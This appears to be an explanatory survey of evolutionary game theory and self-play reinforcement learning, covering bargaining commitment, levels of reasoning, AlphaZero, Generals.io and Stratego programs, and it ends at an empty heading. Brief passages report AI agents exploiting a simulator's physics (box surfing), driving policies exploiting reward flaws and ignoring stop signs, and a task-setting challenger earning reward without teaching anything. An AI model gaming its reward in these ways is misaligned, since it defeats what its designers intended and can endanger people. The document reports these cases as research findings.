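In bargaining, a player who is willing to give up some payoff can end up with more, if the other side knows this. Suppose one player proposes how to divide ten coins and the other accepts or refuses, and both get nothing if the offer is refused. A responder who only wants coins accepts a single coin, so a proposer who knows this offers one. A responder who would rather have nothing than fewer than four coins gets four, if the proposer knows this. The second responder would give up coins to refuse a low offer, but never has to because the proposer doesn't make one.

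Now suppose proposers can't tell responders apart and know only that a share $p$ of them would refuse a low offer. Offering one coin earns a proposer 9 with probability $1 - p$, while offering four earns 6 for certain. If $p$ is below 1/3, proposers offer one coin. Refusers then get nothing while other responders get one coin each, so refusers die out. If $p$ is above 1/3, everyone receives four coins. Refusers then earn no more than responders who would have accepted less, so $p$ can drift back below 1/3.

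A visible sign of resolve, such as an angry face, restores the advantage only if it is hard to fake. If the sign costs nothing, ordinary responders will show it too. Once fewer than a third of those who show it are genuine refusers, proposers go back to offering one coin. An ordinary responder gains three coins by fooling a proposer, so the sign stays reliable if showing it costs ordinary responders more than three coins and genuine refusers less than three.

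### Partly Kantian preferences

Payoff maximisers can lose even when preferences are hidden, if people tend to meet others like themselves. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) study a large population in which pairs play a symmetric game. People don't choose their partners or know their partners' preferences, but they know how likely they are to meet each type, and they play an equilibrium given those probabilities. The index of assortativity, $\sigma$, is the probability that someone of a common type meets someone else of that type, minus the probability that someone of a rare type meets someone of the common type. It is 0 under random matching and 1 if people only meet their own type. For siblings who each take their preferences from a randomly chosen parent, it is 1/2.

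Alger and Weibull allow almost any preferences to compete, and find that a stable population maximises

$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(x,y) + \sigma\,\pi(x,x)$$

where $\pi(x,y)$ is the material payoff from playing $x$ against $y$. The first part is self-interest. The second is what a player would earn if the partner acted in the same way, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's rule of acting only as one could want everyone to act. It isn't altruism, because it puts no weight on the partner's payoff.

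The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 shows where this formula comes from. Suppose players can only cooperate or defect outright. A rare defector among cooperators meets another defector with probability $\sigma$, so it earns $5(1-\sigma) + \sigma = 5 - 4\sigma$ on average. The formula gives the same value to defecting against a cooperator. People with these preferences are therefore tempted to defect only if a rare defector would earn more than the cooperators around it, which happens when $\sigma$ is below 1/2. In general, they already behave as would be best for a rare newcomer, so a newcomer gains nothing by behaving differently.

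In Alger's lake, a $\sigma$ of 1/2 would lower each person's effort from 4 to 3.64 and raise their payoff from 16 to 16.5. The stability result requires that people with the stable preferences have only one best response to the strategy that the population plays, and this example meets that condition. Newcomers with other preferences can also persist if they behave the same way.

### When payoff maximisation wins

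With hidden preferences and random matching, $\sigma$ is 0 and Alger and Weibull's formula reduces to plain payoff maximisation. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, summarise the conditions under which earlier research found that self-interested populations resist invasion:

- The population is very large and has no subgroups, and offspring inherit their single parent's preferences.
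- People don't know each other's preferences but have correct beliefs about how common they are.
- Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

Together these conditions are sufficient and, except in knife-edge cases, necessary. Early humans probably did not meet them, since they lived in groups of perhaps 5 to 150 adults with limited migration. Neighbours in such groups are likely to share ancestors, which favours Kantian preferences, but they also compete for the same local resources, which favours spite. In the extreme case, if two people at Alger's lake competed for a single place in the next generation, each would try to maximise their lead over the other. Their effort would rise to 5 and their payoff would fall to 12.5.

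Conflict between groups selects against spite, because a neighbour's success then helps the whole group survive. In the model of Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, stable preferences include goodwill towards neighbours when the risk of such conflict is high enough. If people instead acquire preferences by copying others, spite can return, because neighbours compete to be copied by the same people.

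## When does selection favour agents that reason about their opponents?

Selection often doesn't favour agents that predict their opponents. In a game that never changes, an agent born with the right move does as well as one that works it out, and with less effort. Reasoning has a clear advantage when agents keep meeting new games. How much reasoning selection favours also depends on how much effort it takes, how the opponents play and whether they can see how an agent thinks.

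### Levels of reasoning

Economists often describe limited reasoning with the level-k model. A level-0 player chooses each action with equal probability. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and plays a best response. A level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, reports that experiments with unfamiliar games place most people at levels 1 and 2, and very few at level 3 or above.

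We can use the hawk-dove game again to see why selection might leave people there. The prize is worth 4, and losing a fight reduces a player's payoff by 6. The table gives the row player's average payoffs.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Against a random opponent, hawk earns 1.5 and dove earns 1, so a level-1 agent plays hawk. A level-2 agent expects a hawk and plays dove. A level-3 agent expects a dove and plays hawk, as the level-1 agent does, so the extra reasoning gains it nothing.

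If a share $p$ of the population is at level 1 and the rest at level 2, level 1 earns $4 - 5p$ and level 2 earns $2 - 2p$. Both earn 2/3 when $p$ is 2/3. Level 2 earns more than level 1 when $p$ is higher and less when $p$ is lower, so the population settles at two thirds level 1 and one third level 2. If the second step of reasoning lowered level 2's earnings by 0.3 per game, its share would fall to 23%, and if it lowered them by 1, level 2 would disappear.

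Mohlin proved that in games of this kind no population made up of a single level is stable. Any mixture of levels, even one that includes random players, can persist if it produces the right proportion of hawks. *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012) extended the analysis to players who learn, where level 1 uses fictitious play and higher levels build on it. Lower levels again survived alongside higher ones under plausible conditions.

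Other games do reward deeper reasoning about opponents. In what Mohlin calls Machiavellian games, the best reply to any strategy is a slightly more cunning one. Mohlin retells an experiment that shows a similar escalation, in which a chimpanzee called Belle knew where food was hidden and a dominant male called Rock kept taking it from her. She began sitting on the food, so he learned to push her aside and search. She then waited until he looked away, so he began wandering off and turning round suddenly just as she was about to uncover it.

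In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 200. If they name the same number, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Naming 196 is a best response to a random opponent, so level-1 players name 196, level-2 players name 195 and level-3 players name 194. If players can't see each other's levels, the highest level present takes over. As with defection in the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves players worse off, since level-3 players earn 194 from each other and level-1 players would have earned 196.

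Mohlin then supposed that players can recognise anyone who reasons less deeply than they do. Two players at the same level also recognise each other and play the Nash equilibrium, in which both name 2 and earn 2. When a level-2 player meets a level-1 player, the first earns 197 and the second 193. A population with only these two levels settles at about half of each. The level-1 players benefit because their opponents know that they will name a high number, much as visible preferences can act as a commitment. The two levels would still coexist if players at the same level cooperated a little, as long as they earned less than 193 from each other.

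### Being right without being smart

Reasoning had even less of an advantage in an earlier model. In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) modelled competition between "dumb" players, who each inherit one fixed strategy, and a hierarchy of smart players. A smart-1 player knows the payoffs and what the dumb players do, and chooses only strategies that could be a best response given that knowledge. A smart-2 player also anticipates the smart-1 players, and so on. If several strategies qualify, the player follows an inherited preference.

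In the prisoner's dilemma, dumb cooperators die out, but dumb defectors survive because smart players also defect and so earn the same payoff. Stahl proved a similar result for any symmetric two-player game with finitely many strategies. If the population's overall behaviour settles down, neither the dumb players nor any level of smart players disappears. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". If thinking reduces a player's payoff by more at each level, and the reduction grows without limit, levels above some point die out.

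Stahl argued that his result need not depend on everyone playing a single game forever, because dumb players could inherit a separate response to each game. With ten games and two strategies in each, there are only 1,024 possible sets of responses, one of which is right in every game. Stahl suspected that even with infinitely many games, players could get by with a rough classification, such as recognising which strategies are dominated.

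### Games that keep changing

Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, reached the opposite conclusion with a model that keeps introducing new outcomes. In its simplest version, a first mover goes left or right, and a second mover then picks one of two outcomes on that side. The four outcomes in each game are drawn at random from a pool that occasionally gains a new one. Each player knows what every outcome is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other player.

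Naive first movers treat every game as a separate problem, so in a new game they can respond only to their own payoffs. The model otherwise favours them by assuming that they play perfectly the second time they see a game. Sophisticated first movers keep track of what second movers choose from each pair of outcomes. They learn second movers' preferences this way, so they can predict choices in games that nobody has played.

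Suppose going left earns the first mover 4 or 1, and going right earns 3 or 2, depending on which outcome the second mover then chooses. If the second mover is equally likely to prefer either outcome in each pair, a naive first mover averages 2.5 either way. A sophisticated first mover goes left only when the second mover will choose the outcome worth 4. It therefore gets 4 half the time and averages 2.5 otherwise, for 3.25 overall.

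Preferences are also much quicker to learn than games. With 100 outcomes in the pool, there are 100 million possible games but only 4,950 pairs of outcomes. Suppose that whenever the pool contains $n$ outcomes, players play $n^2$ games before the next outcome arrives. By the time they finish with a pool of 100, they have played about 338,000 games. They have then seen a typical pair dozens of times, but at most 0.34% of the possible games.

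Robalino and Robson let the number of games between new outcomes grow as $n^{\alpha}$. They proved that if $\alpha$ is between 1 and 3, sophisticated players who make the best use of what they have learned take over the population of first movers. (With $A$ choices per move instead of two, the upper limit is $A^2 - 1$.) They do so even if sophistication slightly reduces their payoff in every game. If $\alpha$ is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to learn even the pairs. If it is above 3, naive players eventually recognise nearly every game they face and may do just as well.

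The result differs from Stahl's because no naive player can start with a fixed rule that is right in every new game. Any such rule depends only on the player's own payoffs, but the best choice in a new game depends on the other player's. The rule therefore goes wrong in some fraction of new games, however long play continues. One could construct a rule that got every game right in a particular history, but only by knowing in advance which outcomes would turn up. Stahl's rough classification doesn't help either, since his players know the whole payoff table and never need to find out what others want.

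The theorem assumes that each role has a large population, so that one player's choices barely affect what others learn. In a small group, a second mover might choose a worse outcome to mislead first movers about its preferences, like the firm in the earlier teaching example. The sophistication is fairly modest, at least with two movers. It consists of a record of other players' choices and a rule for using it, and Robalino and Robson remark that their players could be "zombies" with no inner thoughts. People seem to learn this way. In an experiment Robalino and Robson describe, participants who played a simplified version of the game became significantly better at predicting opponents' preferences but did not learn complete games.

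### How many levels are useful?

Repeated play gives a player time to work out how a particular opponent thinks. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) simulated five kinds of learner, labelled levels 0 to 4. Level 0 estimates how likely the opponent is to make each move. Level 1 assumes that the opponent is a level-0 learner and tries to infer the opponent's current beliefs. Levels 2 to 4 must also work out which lower level they are facing.

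All 25 pairings played two games, with 500 simulations of each. One was hide and seek, which is the same as matching pennies. The other was the battle of the sexes, in which both players gain by choosing the same option but disagree about which is better. The researchers then put the payoffs after 512 rounds into the replicator dynamic.

In hide and seek, the deeper reasoner always won. Level 0 died out first, then levels 1, 2 and 3, leaving only level 4. But a player gained less from an opponent several levels below it than from one just below, because the deeper reasoner had more possibilities to sort through before it could predict the opponent. Level 4 was the highest level in the simulation, so we can't tell from this result whether selection would eventually stop favouring deeper reasoning by itself.

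In the battle of the sexes, the population settled into a mixture of level-1 and level-2 players. Two level-0 players failed to coordinate, as did two level-1 players. A level-1 player did best of all with a partner who reasoned more deeply and could predict its choice and go along with it. Two level-2 players also coordinated well, because one came to treat its partner as level 0 and the other came to treat its partner as level 1. Reasoning beyond level 2 brought no further benefit.

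Devaine and colleagues also varied how often players played each game. Once cooperative encounters were common enough, agents with low levels of reasoning about their opponents dominated. Longer matches reduced the number of cooperative encounters needed for this to happen. Adding players who always used a Nash equilibrium strategy changed little because they never survived. Simple reinforcement learners survived only when matches were very short. These results don't depend on a fitness penalty for more sophisticated reasoning.

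Mistakes can also keep reasoning shallow. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) studies the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take 80% of a pot, leaving the rest to the other player, or to pass. The pot starts at 0.50 and doubles with every pass, so taking at step 1 gives the players 0.40 and 0.10, and taking at step 3 gives them 1.60 and 0.40. There are four steps, and if nobody takes, the first player gets 80% of the final pot. The second player should therefore take at step 4, so the first should take at step 3, and so on back to the start. In experiments, most people pass at least once.

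Each simulated player inherited a belief about when others would take, and a depth of reasoning from 0 to 4. At each level of reasoning, a player planned to take one step earlier if that increased its payoff, and sometimes erred by a step in either direction. A population of 500 players evolved, with 25 possible combinations of belief and depth. Lenaerts and colleagues fitted the strength of selection and the error rate to human play, which gave an error rate of about 19%. At these settings, depth 2 was the most common and depth 4 the least common, again with no penalty for deeper reasoning.

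Most of the reasoners also held overly optimistic beliefs. One successful type began by assuming that nobody would ever take, reasoned three levels down from there, and took about halfway through. In a contest between this type and players who took immediately, the latter always won if the error rate was 6% or less. Above about 12%, selection favoured the optimists because they could let the pot grow when they met each other.

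This finding is fragile. It relies on players keeping their earlier plan when a further level of reasoning shows no gain. Under two other reasoning rules, the best match to human behaviour came from depths 0 and 1, and strong selection led players back to taking immediately. In a version where the pot never grows, players who didn't reason at all were the most common. Since the researchers tuned the model to human data, its resemblance to human play is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

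### Brains for social dilemmas

The levels in these models are fixed in advance. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, instead let the way players make decisions evolve. Each player was a small neural network that received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Mutations could add or remove neurons, up to ten for computation and ten for memory, and every neuron reduced fitness. A network with no neurons always cooperated or always defected.

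Populations of 50 played either a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a repeated snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, as in hawk-dove, the best reply to cooperation is to defect and the best reply to defection is to cooperate. Each game had ten runs of 50,000 generations. Networks resembling tit-for-tat appeared in both games, along with more forgiving versions that retaliated only after two or more defections.

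Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising from its single-round equilibrium, which is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and about 23% in the snowdrift game. Telling cooperators from defectors is most useful at that stage. Once cooperation was widespread, simple cooperators could spread, and defectors then exploited them. This resembles the earlier cycle in which unconditional cooperators drift into a population of tit-for-tat players, but here selection against neurons helps the simple cooperators spread.

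McNally and colleagues also found signs of an arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for extra neurons was stronger when there were more conditional cooperators, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when more than half of all moves were cooperative, and at lower levels of cooperation the relationship was slightly negative. The number of neurons measures a network's capacity for complicated behaviour, but not how well it plays. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated slightly less on average.

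A player can also use its model of others to decide whom to help. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief $b$ that the other player is a Bayesian Reciprocator too:

$$\text{utility} = \text{own payoff} + b \times \text{other's payoff}$$

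Suppose a Bayesian Reciprocator can pay 1 to give another player 3. It does so if $3b > 1$, or $b > 1/3$, where $b$ is the probability it assigns to the other player also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. It starts with $b$ at 1/2, so it gives to strangers. If a stranger with the same opportunity keeps the money, $b$ drops to about 2%, because another Bayesian Reciprocator would have kept it only by mistake. But if the agent had kept the money first, the stranger's refusal might be justified retaliation, so $b$ falls much less. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs a model of what the other player believes about it.

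Bayesian Reciprocators competed with selfish players and unconditional altruists in a population of ten. Every interaction was a new game with different costs, benefits and numbers of options, so a strategy that copies a specific move, like tit-for-tat, could not be defined. Selfish players were the most common type when pairs met only once or twice, but Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common when pairs played three or more rounds. In matches of nine rounds, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were errors.

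The Bayesian Reciprocators also did well in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and other well-known strategies. Cooperation among those strategies collapsed when more than 10% of moves were mistakes, while the Bayesian Reciprocators could cope with two to three times as many. However, they had an important advantage, because they started out knowing every type of player in the contest. An agent of a type they didn't know, such as one that cooperated until it could gain enough from a single defection, would be a harder test.

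### When noisier learners do better

A player who responds less accurately to payoffs can sometimes gain by making a more responsive opponent adjust. In Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, two learners repeatedly play the same game. At each step, one of them compares its current payoff $\pi$ with the payoff $\pi'$ of its other move, and switches with probability

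$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi'-\pi)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the learner's sensitivity. At $\beta = 0$ the learner chooses either move with equal probability, and at very high values it always picks the better move.

In one snowdrift game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0.1 and the defector gets 1.5. The table shows the row player's long-run average payoff for a noisy learner with a sensitivity of 2 and a precise one with a sensitivity of 16.

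| | Other is noisy | Other is precise |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Precise | 0.63 | 0.73 |

When they meet, the noisy learner earns 0.74 and the precise one 0.63. Suppose the noisy learner is the lone cooperator, earning 0.1. Defecting would earn it nothing, but the difference is so small that it switches 45% of the time anyway. The precise learner then faces a defector and switches to cooperation with a probability of 83%, which leaves the noisy learner with 1.5. The reverse happens less often, because the noisy learner has more to lose by switching when it earns 1.5. Similarly, in the earlier duopoly, firms that copied the winner out-earned firms that chose best responses. Couto and colleagues point to a parallel in biology, where the slower-evolving of two cooperating species can benefit more.

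As in hawk-dove, each type does better against the other type than the other type does against itself. When sensitivity can evolve in small steps in this game, it rises from zero and stops at about 5.6, even though the model imposes no penalty for greater precision. In some stag hunts, where both players gain most by cooperating but defecting is safer, the population splits into a nearly random group and a highly responsive one. Couto and colleagues tried four other learning rules, including a version of fictitious play, and found games for each in which sensitivity stops rising at a finite level. In most prisoner's dilemmas, however, sensitivity keeps rising, and average payoffs fall as the players get better at defecting.

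## How does playing against itself make an agent stronger?

A program that trains against a fixed opponent learns little more once it wins nearly every game. In self-play, a program's opponents are current or past copies of itself, so they improve when it does. Self-play has produced superhuman players of Go, Stratego and the online strategy game Generals.io. These programs also relied on exact simulators and tens of millions of games, and some used search, so competition explains only part of their strength.

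### An opponent of the right strength

Researchers often measure playing strength with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64%. If a program improves by 10 points, its win rate against an equal opponent rises from 50% to 51.4%. Against an opponent it already beats 99% of the time, the rate rises only to 99.06%, and telling this improvement from luck takes about 25 times as many games. A far stronger opponent is just as uninformative, because the program loses whatever it tries.

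A program that plays a copy of itself wins half the time on average, however good it gets, so small improvements remain detectable. For the same reason, the win rate doesn't measure overall progress, and researchers have to test the program against older versions or outside opponents.

A program that plays against itself learns to exploit its own mistakes, and it then does better by avoiding them. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives TD-Gammon as an early example of self-play. Gerald Tesauro's program, described in 1995, was the first to compete with human experts at backgammon.

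### Learning from wins and losses

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in most recent systems a neural network computes these probabilities.

Take a single decision. The agent keeps a score $\theta_i$ for each action and chooses action $i$ with a probability $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If action $i$ earns $F_i$ on average and the whole policy earns $\bar F$, then raising the score changes the average reward at the rate

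$$\frac{\partial \bar F}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(F_i - \bar F)$$

These slopes make up the policy gradient, and the agent moves its scores a small step in their direction. As in the replicator dynamic, actions that earn more than average become more common. Because of the extra factor $\pi_i$, the scores of rarely chosen actions change slowly.

A game has many decisions and only one result, so the agent also needs a way to assign credit. It learns to estimate the value of each position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If a move takes the agent from a position worth 0 to one worth 0.3, the move's advantage is about 0.3. Plain policy-gradient self-play then repeats four steps:

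1. The current network plays both sides of many games, choosing moves at random according to its probabilities.
2. The program scores each win as +1 and each loss as −1, and estimates the advantage of every move.
3. It adjusts the network to make moves with positive advantages more likely and moves with negative advantages less likely.
4. The new network takes over both sides, and the process starts again.

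If step 3 changes the network too much, the games from step 1 are no longer a good guide, since both the player and its opponent now behave differently. A popular method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right]$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage and $\rho$ is the move's new probability divided by its old one. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a good move had a probability of 50%, raising it above 60% brings no further gain until the network has played new games.

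### A superhuman agent for Generals.io

In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, build up armies and try to capture each other's "general". They see only their own territory and the cells next to it, and both move at the same time, every half second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for this game with PPO, using no human games and no reward except the final result. The agent trained only against the current version of itself.

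Self-play alone could not train the agent from scratch. Two players that move at random almost never find each other's general on a full-size map, so there are hardly any wins to learn from. The researchers first placed the generals 2 to 6 cells apart, then increased the distance in five stages until they were 17 to 28 cells apart. The agent moved to the next stage whenever it won at least 60% of its test games against an opponent that moved at random.

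The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors (GPUs), playing about 40 billion turns against itself, or roughly 50 million games. The researchers then entered it on the public ladder for two months, where it came first in all ten weekly standings.

| Human opponents | Agent's wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| All players rated 100 or above | 110 | 48 | 70% |
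| All players | 877 | 192 | 82% |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu were the two highest-rated humans, and players regard Mithraaaa as the best of all time. Their rows include 15 games played after the two months. The result against shimatetsu is less certain because it comes from only 50 games. Some of the agent's advantage over people may come from speed, since it needed about 0.03 seconds per move on a laptop. But speed doesn't explain its 13–0 record against Human.exe, the strongest hand-written program, or its 22–1 record against zero v3, an earlier learning agent that had started from human games.

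Straka and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it matters:

- **Averaging.** The version that played on the ladder used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. In three large runs, the averaged network was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one on average, from round 4,000 on. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 32 points. The researchers suggest that averaging preserves skills against opponents that the latest network no longer meets.
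- **Filtering.** The agent trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. After 24 hours, runs that discarded some of the moves were 150 to 250 points ahead of runs that used every move. They learned about equally fast per turn played, but each round took less time.
- **Shaped rewards.** Extra rewards for having more land and troops than the opponent gave a lead of about 150 points after 24 hours and about 90 after 48. The final agent did without them and trained for much longer.
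- **Schedules.** Three ways of gradually reducing the learning rate and the randomness of play gave similar results, with one run of each.

As discussed earlier, average strategies can approach equilibrium while current play keeps cycling. Averaging a network's parameters is a similar idea, but that theorem doesn't cover it.

### How AlphaZero learns from search

The Generals.io agent chooses moves without looking ahead. Chess programs have long combined a search function, which examines possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions reached. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned through search and self-play, had won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion.

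Its successor, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the following loop:

1. For the current position, the network gives a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction of the result, $v$.
2. The program explores possible continuations in 800 simulations. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions and that it has rarely tried so far.
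3. The share of visits that each move received gives an improved set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program draws its move from these.
4. When the game ends, the program records the result $z$ as −1, 0 or +1.
5. It adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term of the loss penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicts 0.2 and the player wins, which counts as 1, this term is 0.64. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's. If the network gives two moves 50% each, but the search visits the first 600 times and the second 200 times, this term is 0.69. It would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search's proportions of 75% and 25%. The third term keeps the parameters small.

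AlphaZero's network learns to predict the moves its search finds. The next search uses the improved network and so finds better moves for the network to learn from. Policy-gradient self-play learns which moves were good only from the final result, while AlphaZero also learns from the search in every position.

AlphaZero trained by playing 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go against itself. In matches of 100 games, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

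AlphaGo Zero also used a form of selection, in which a new network replaced the current best network only if it won 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with the latest network. It still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, by 60 games to 40.

### Autocurricula

Leibo and colleagues ask how agents come to face harder problems that no one designed. They imagine a person alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The solution is to place stones all along the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

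Self-play creates a sequence of challenges called an autocurriculum. When one player finds a good strategy, the other's best response changes, and learning that response often creates a new problem for the first player. The problems do not necessarily get harder, since players of rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the same three forever.

In the best-known demonstration, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had teams of one to three hiders play hide-and-seek against one to three seekers in a physics simulator with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned +1 at each moment when all of them were hidden and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. Hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. The only other incentive was a penalty for leaving the play area.

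| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From early on | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 to 130 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away from their shelter |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and "surf" it to the shelter |
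| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps, but agents learned to surf on boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along while standing on a box and holding it. The reward stayed the same throughout, so each new problem came from the other team's behaviour. But the game contained a limited number of problems, and the researchers thought it unlikely that agents would get beyond these six stages.

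Competition between teams can also produce teamwork. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues found that simulated football players progressed from moving randomly to chasing the ball, and then showed signs of cooperation.

### Stratego

Stratego is harder for self-play because players hide the identity of their 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways, and a good player has to bluff. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match took three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, so he had time to look for weaknesses.

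Ataraxos learned through a policy-gradient method designed to reduce the cycles and chaos that can arise when two learners adapt to each other. Training began with large updates and a strong penalty for straying far from random play, and both then shrank. If the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but its play became less varied, which often made it easy to exploit.

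Ataraxos also searches during a match. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move under many such predictions. It then adjusts its move probabilities as it does in training, but only for the current decision.

### Driving

Several groups have applied self-play to simulated driving, with copies of one policy controlling many cars. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that as the policy improves, the surrounding cars also drive better. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), self-play on thousands of traffic scenarios has produced agents that reach their destination more than 99% of the time, with few collisions.

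A policy that learns to reach its destination in simulation may still drive badly among people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that crossed intersections without collisions but ignored stop signs, exploited flaws in the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. This reliance is unsurprising in a policy trained mostly with copies of itself. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with humans, and it uses a model of human driving to keep them closer to normal behaviour.

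### Conditions for success

The board and strategy games above have exact rules, fast simulators and a clear winner, and all the programs played an enormous number of games.

| Program | Training games | Hardware for self-play training | Search during matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 44 million | 5,064 specialised processors, 9 hours | Yes |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | 163 million | 16 GPUs, 7 days | Yes |
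| Generals.io agent | About 50 million | 4 GPUs, 7 days | No |

The Generals.io simulator can run more than 40 million turns per second on one GPU. When Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games in it, the board matched the real game's after every turn. This accuracy matters because agents may learn to exploit a simulator's errors, as the box-surfing seekers did.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) observes that most successes of self-play come from variants of zero-sum games. Driving has no clear winner, and drivers' interests partly coincide. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, including those unlike its training opponents. A driving agent that has learned to coordinate with copies of itself has no such guarantee with other drivers.

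Self-play can also fail when one side sets the tasks. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a clever enough "challenger", which creates programming problems for a "solver", can earn high rewards with problems that teach the solver nothing useful.

### How much of the skill comes from competition?

Search makes agents measurably stronger. It raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the same program without search. Even without search, a version of Ataraxos for Barrage, a smaller form of Stratego, narrowly beat Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. Search seems to matter more in Go. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, found that doubling the amount of search still added about 200 rating points after training had finished. Its network never fully mastered "ladders",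 long forced sequences that a player must work out move by move.

The learning method matters too. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, lost to Niemeijer and most of the other top players it met at the 2023 world championship. It played about 5.5 billion training games, over 30 times as many as Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost at least $3 million at 2025 prices, compared with less than $8,000 for Ataraxos. Both programs learned Stratego through self-play, so competition can't account for the difference.

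Whether competition produces new strategies can depend on the scale of training. In hide-and-seek, agents trained on small batches of experience per update never learned to defend against ramps, although the game and the rewards were the same as in runs with larger batches.

Few experiments have removed the competition and kept the rest of the setup. Baker and colleagues tried rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for hiding or seeking. These agents moved boxes a lot when they were rewarded only for new box positions, but much less when they were rewarded for novelty in everything they could observe. Competition led agents towards useful behaviour without anyone specifying which details mattered.

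In driving, *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled only one car with a self-play version that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. Their average scores were similar, even though the self-play version had trained for twice as many updates. Ordinary traffic may be challenging enough for a learning driver, whereas in Go or Stratego nearly all the difficulty comes from the opponent.

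## Why does training by competition stall or leave weaknesses, and what helps?

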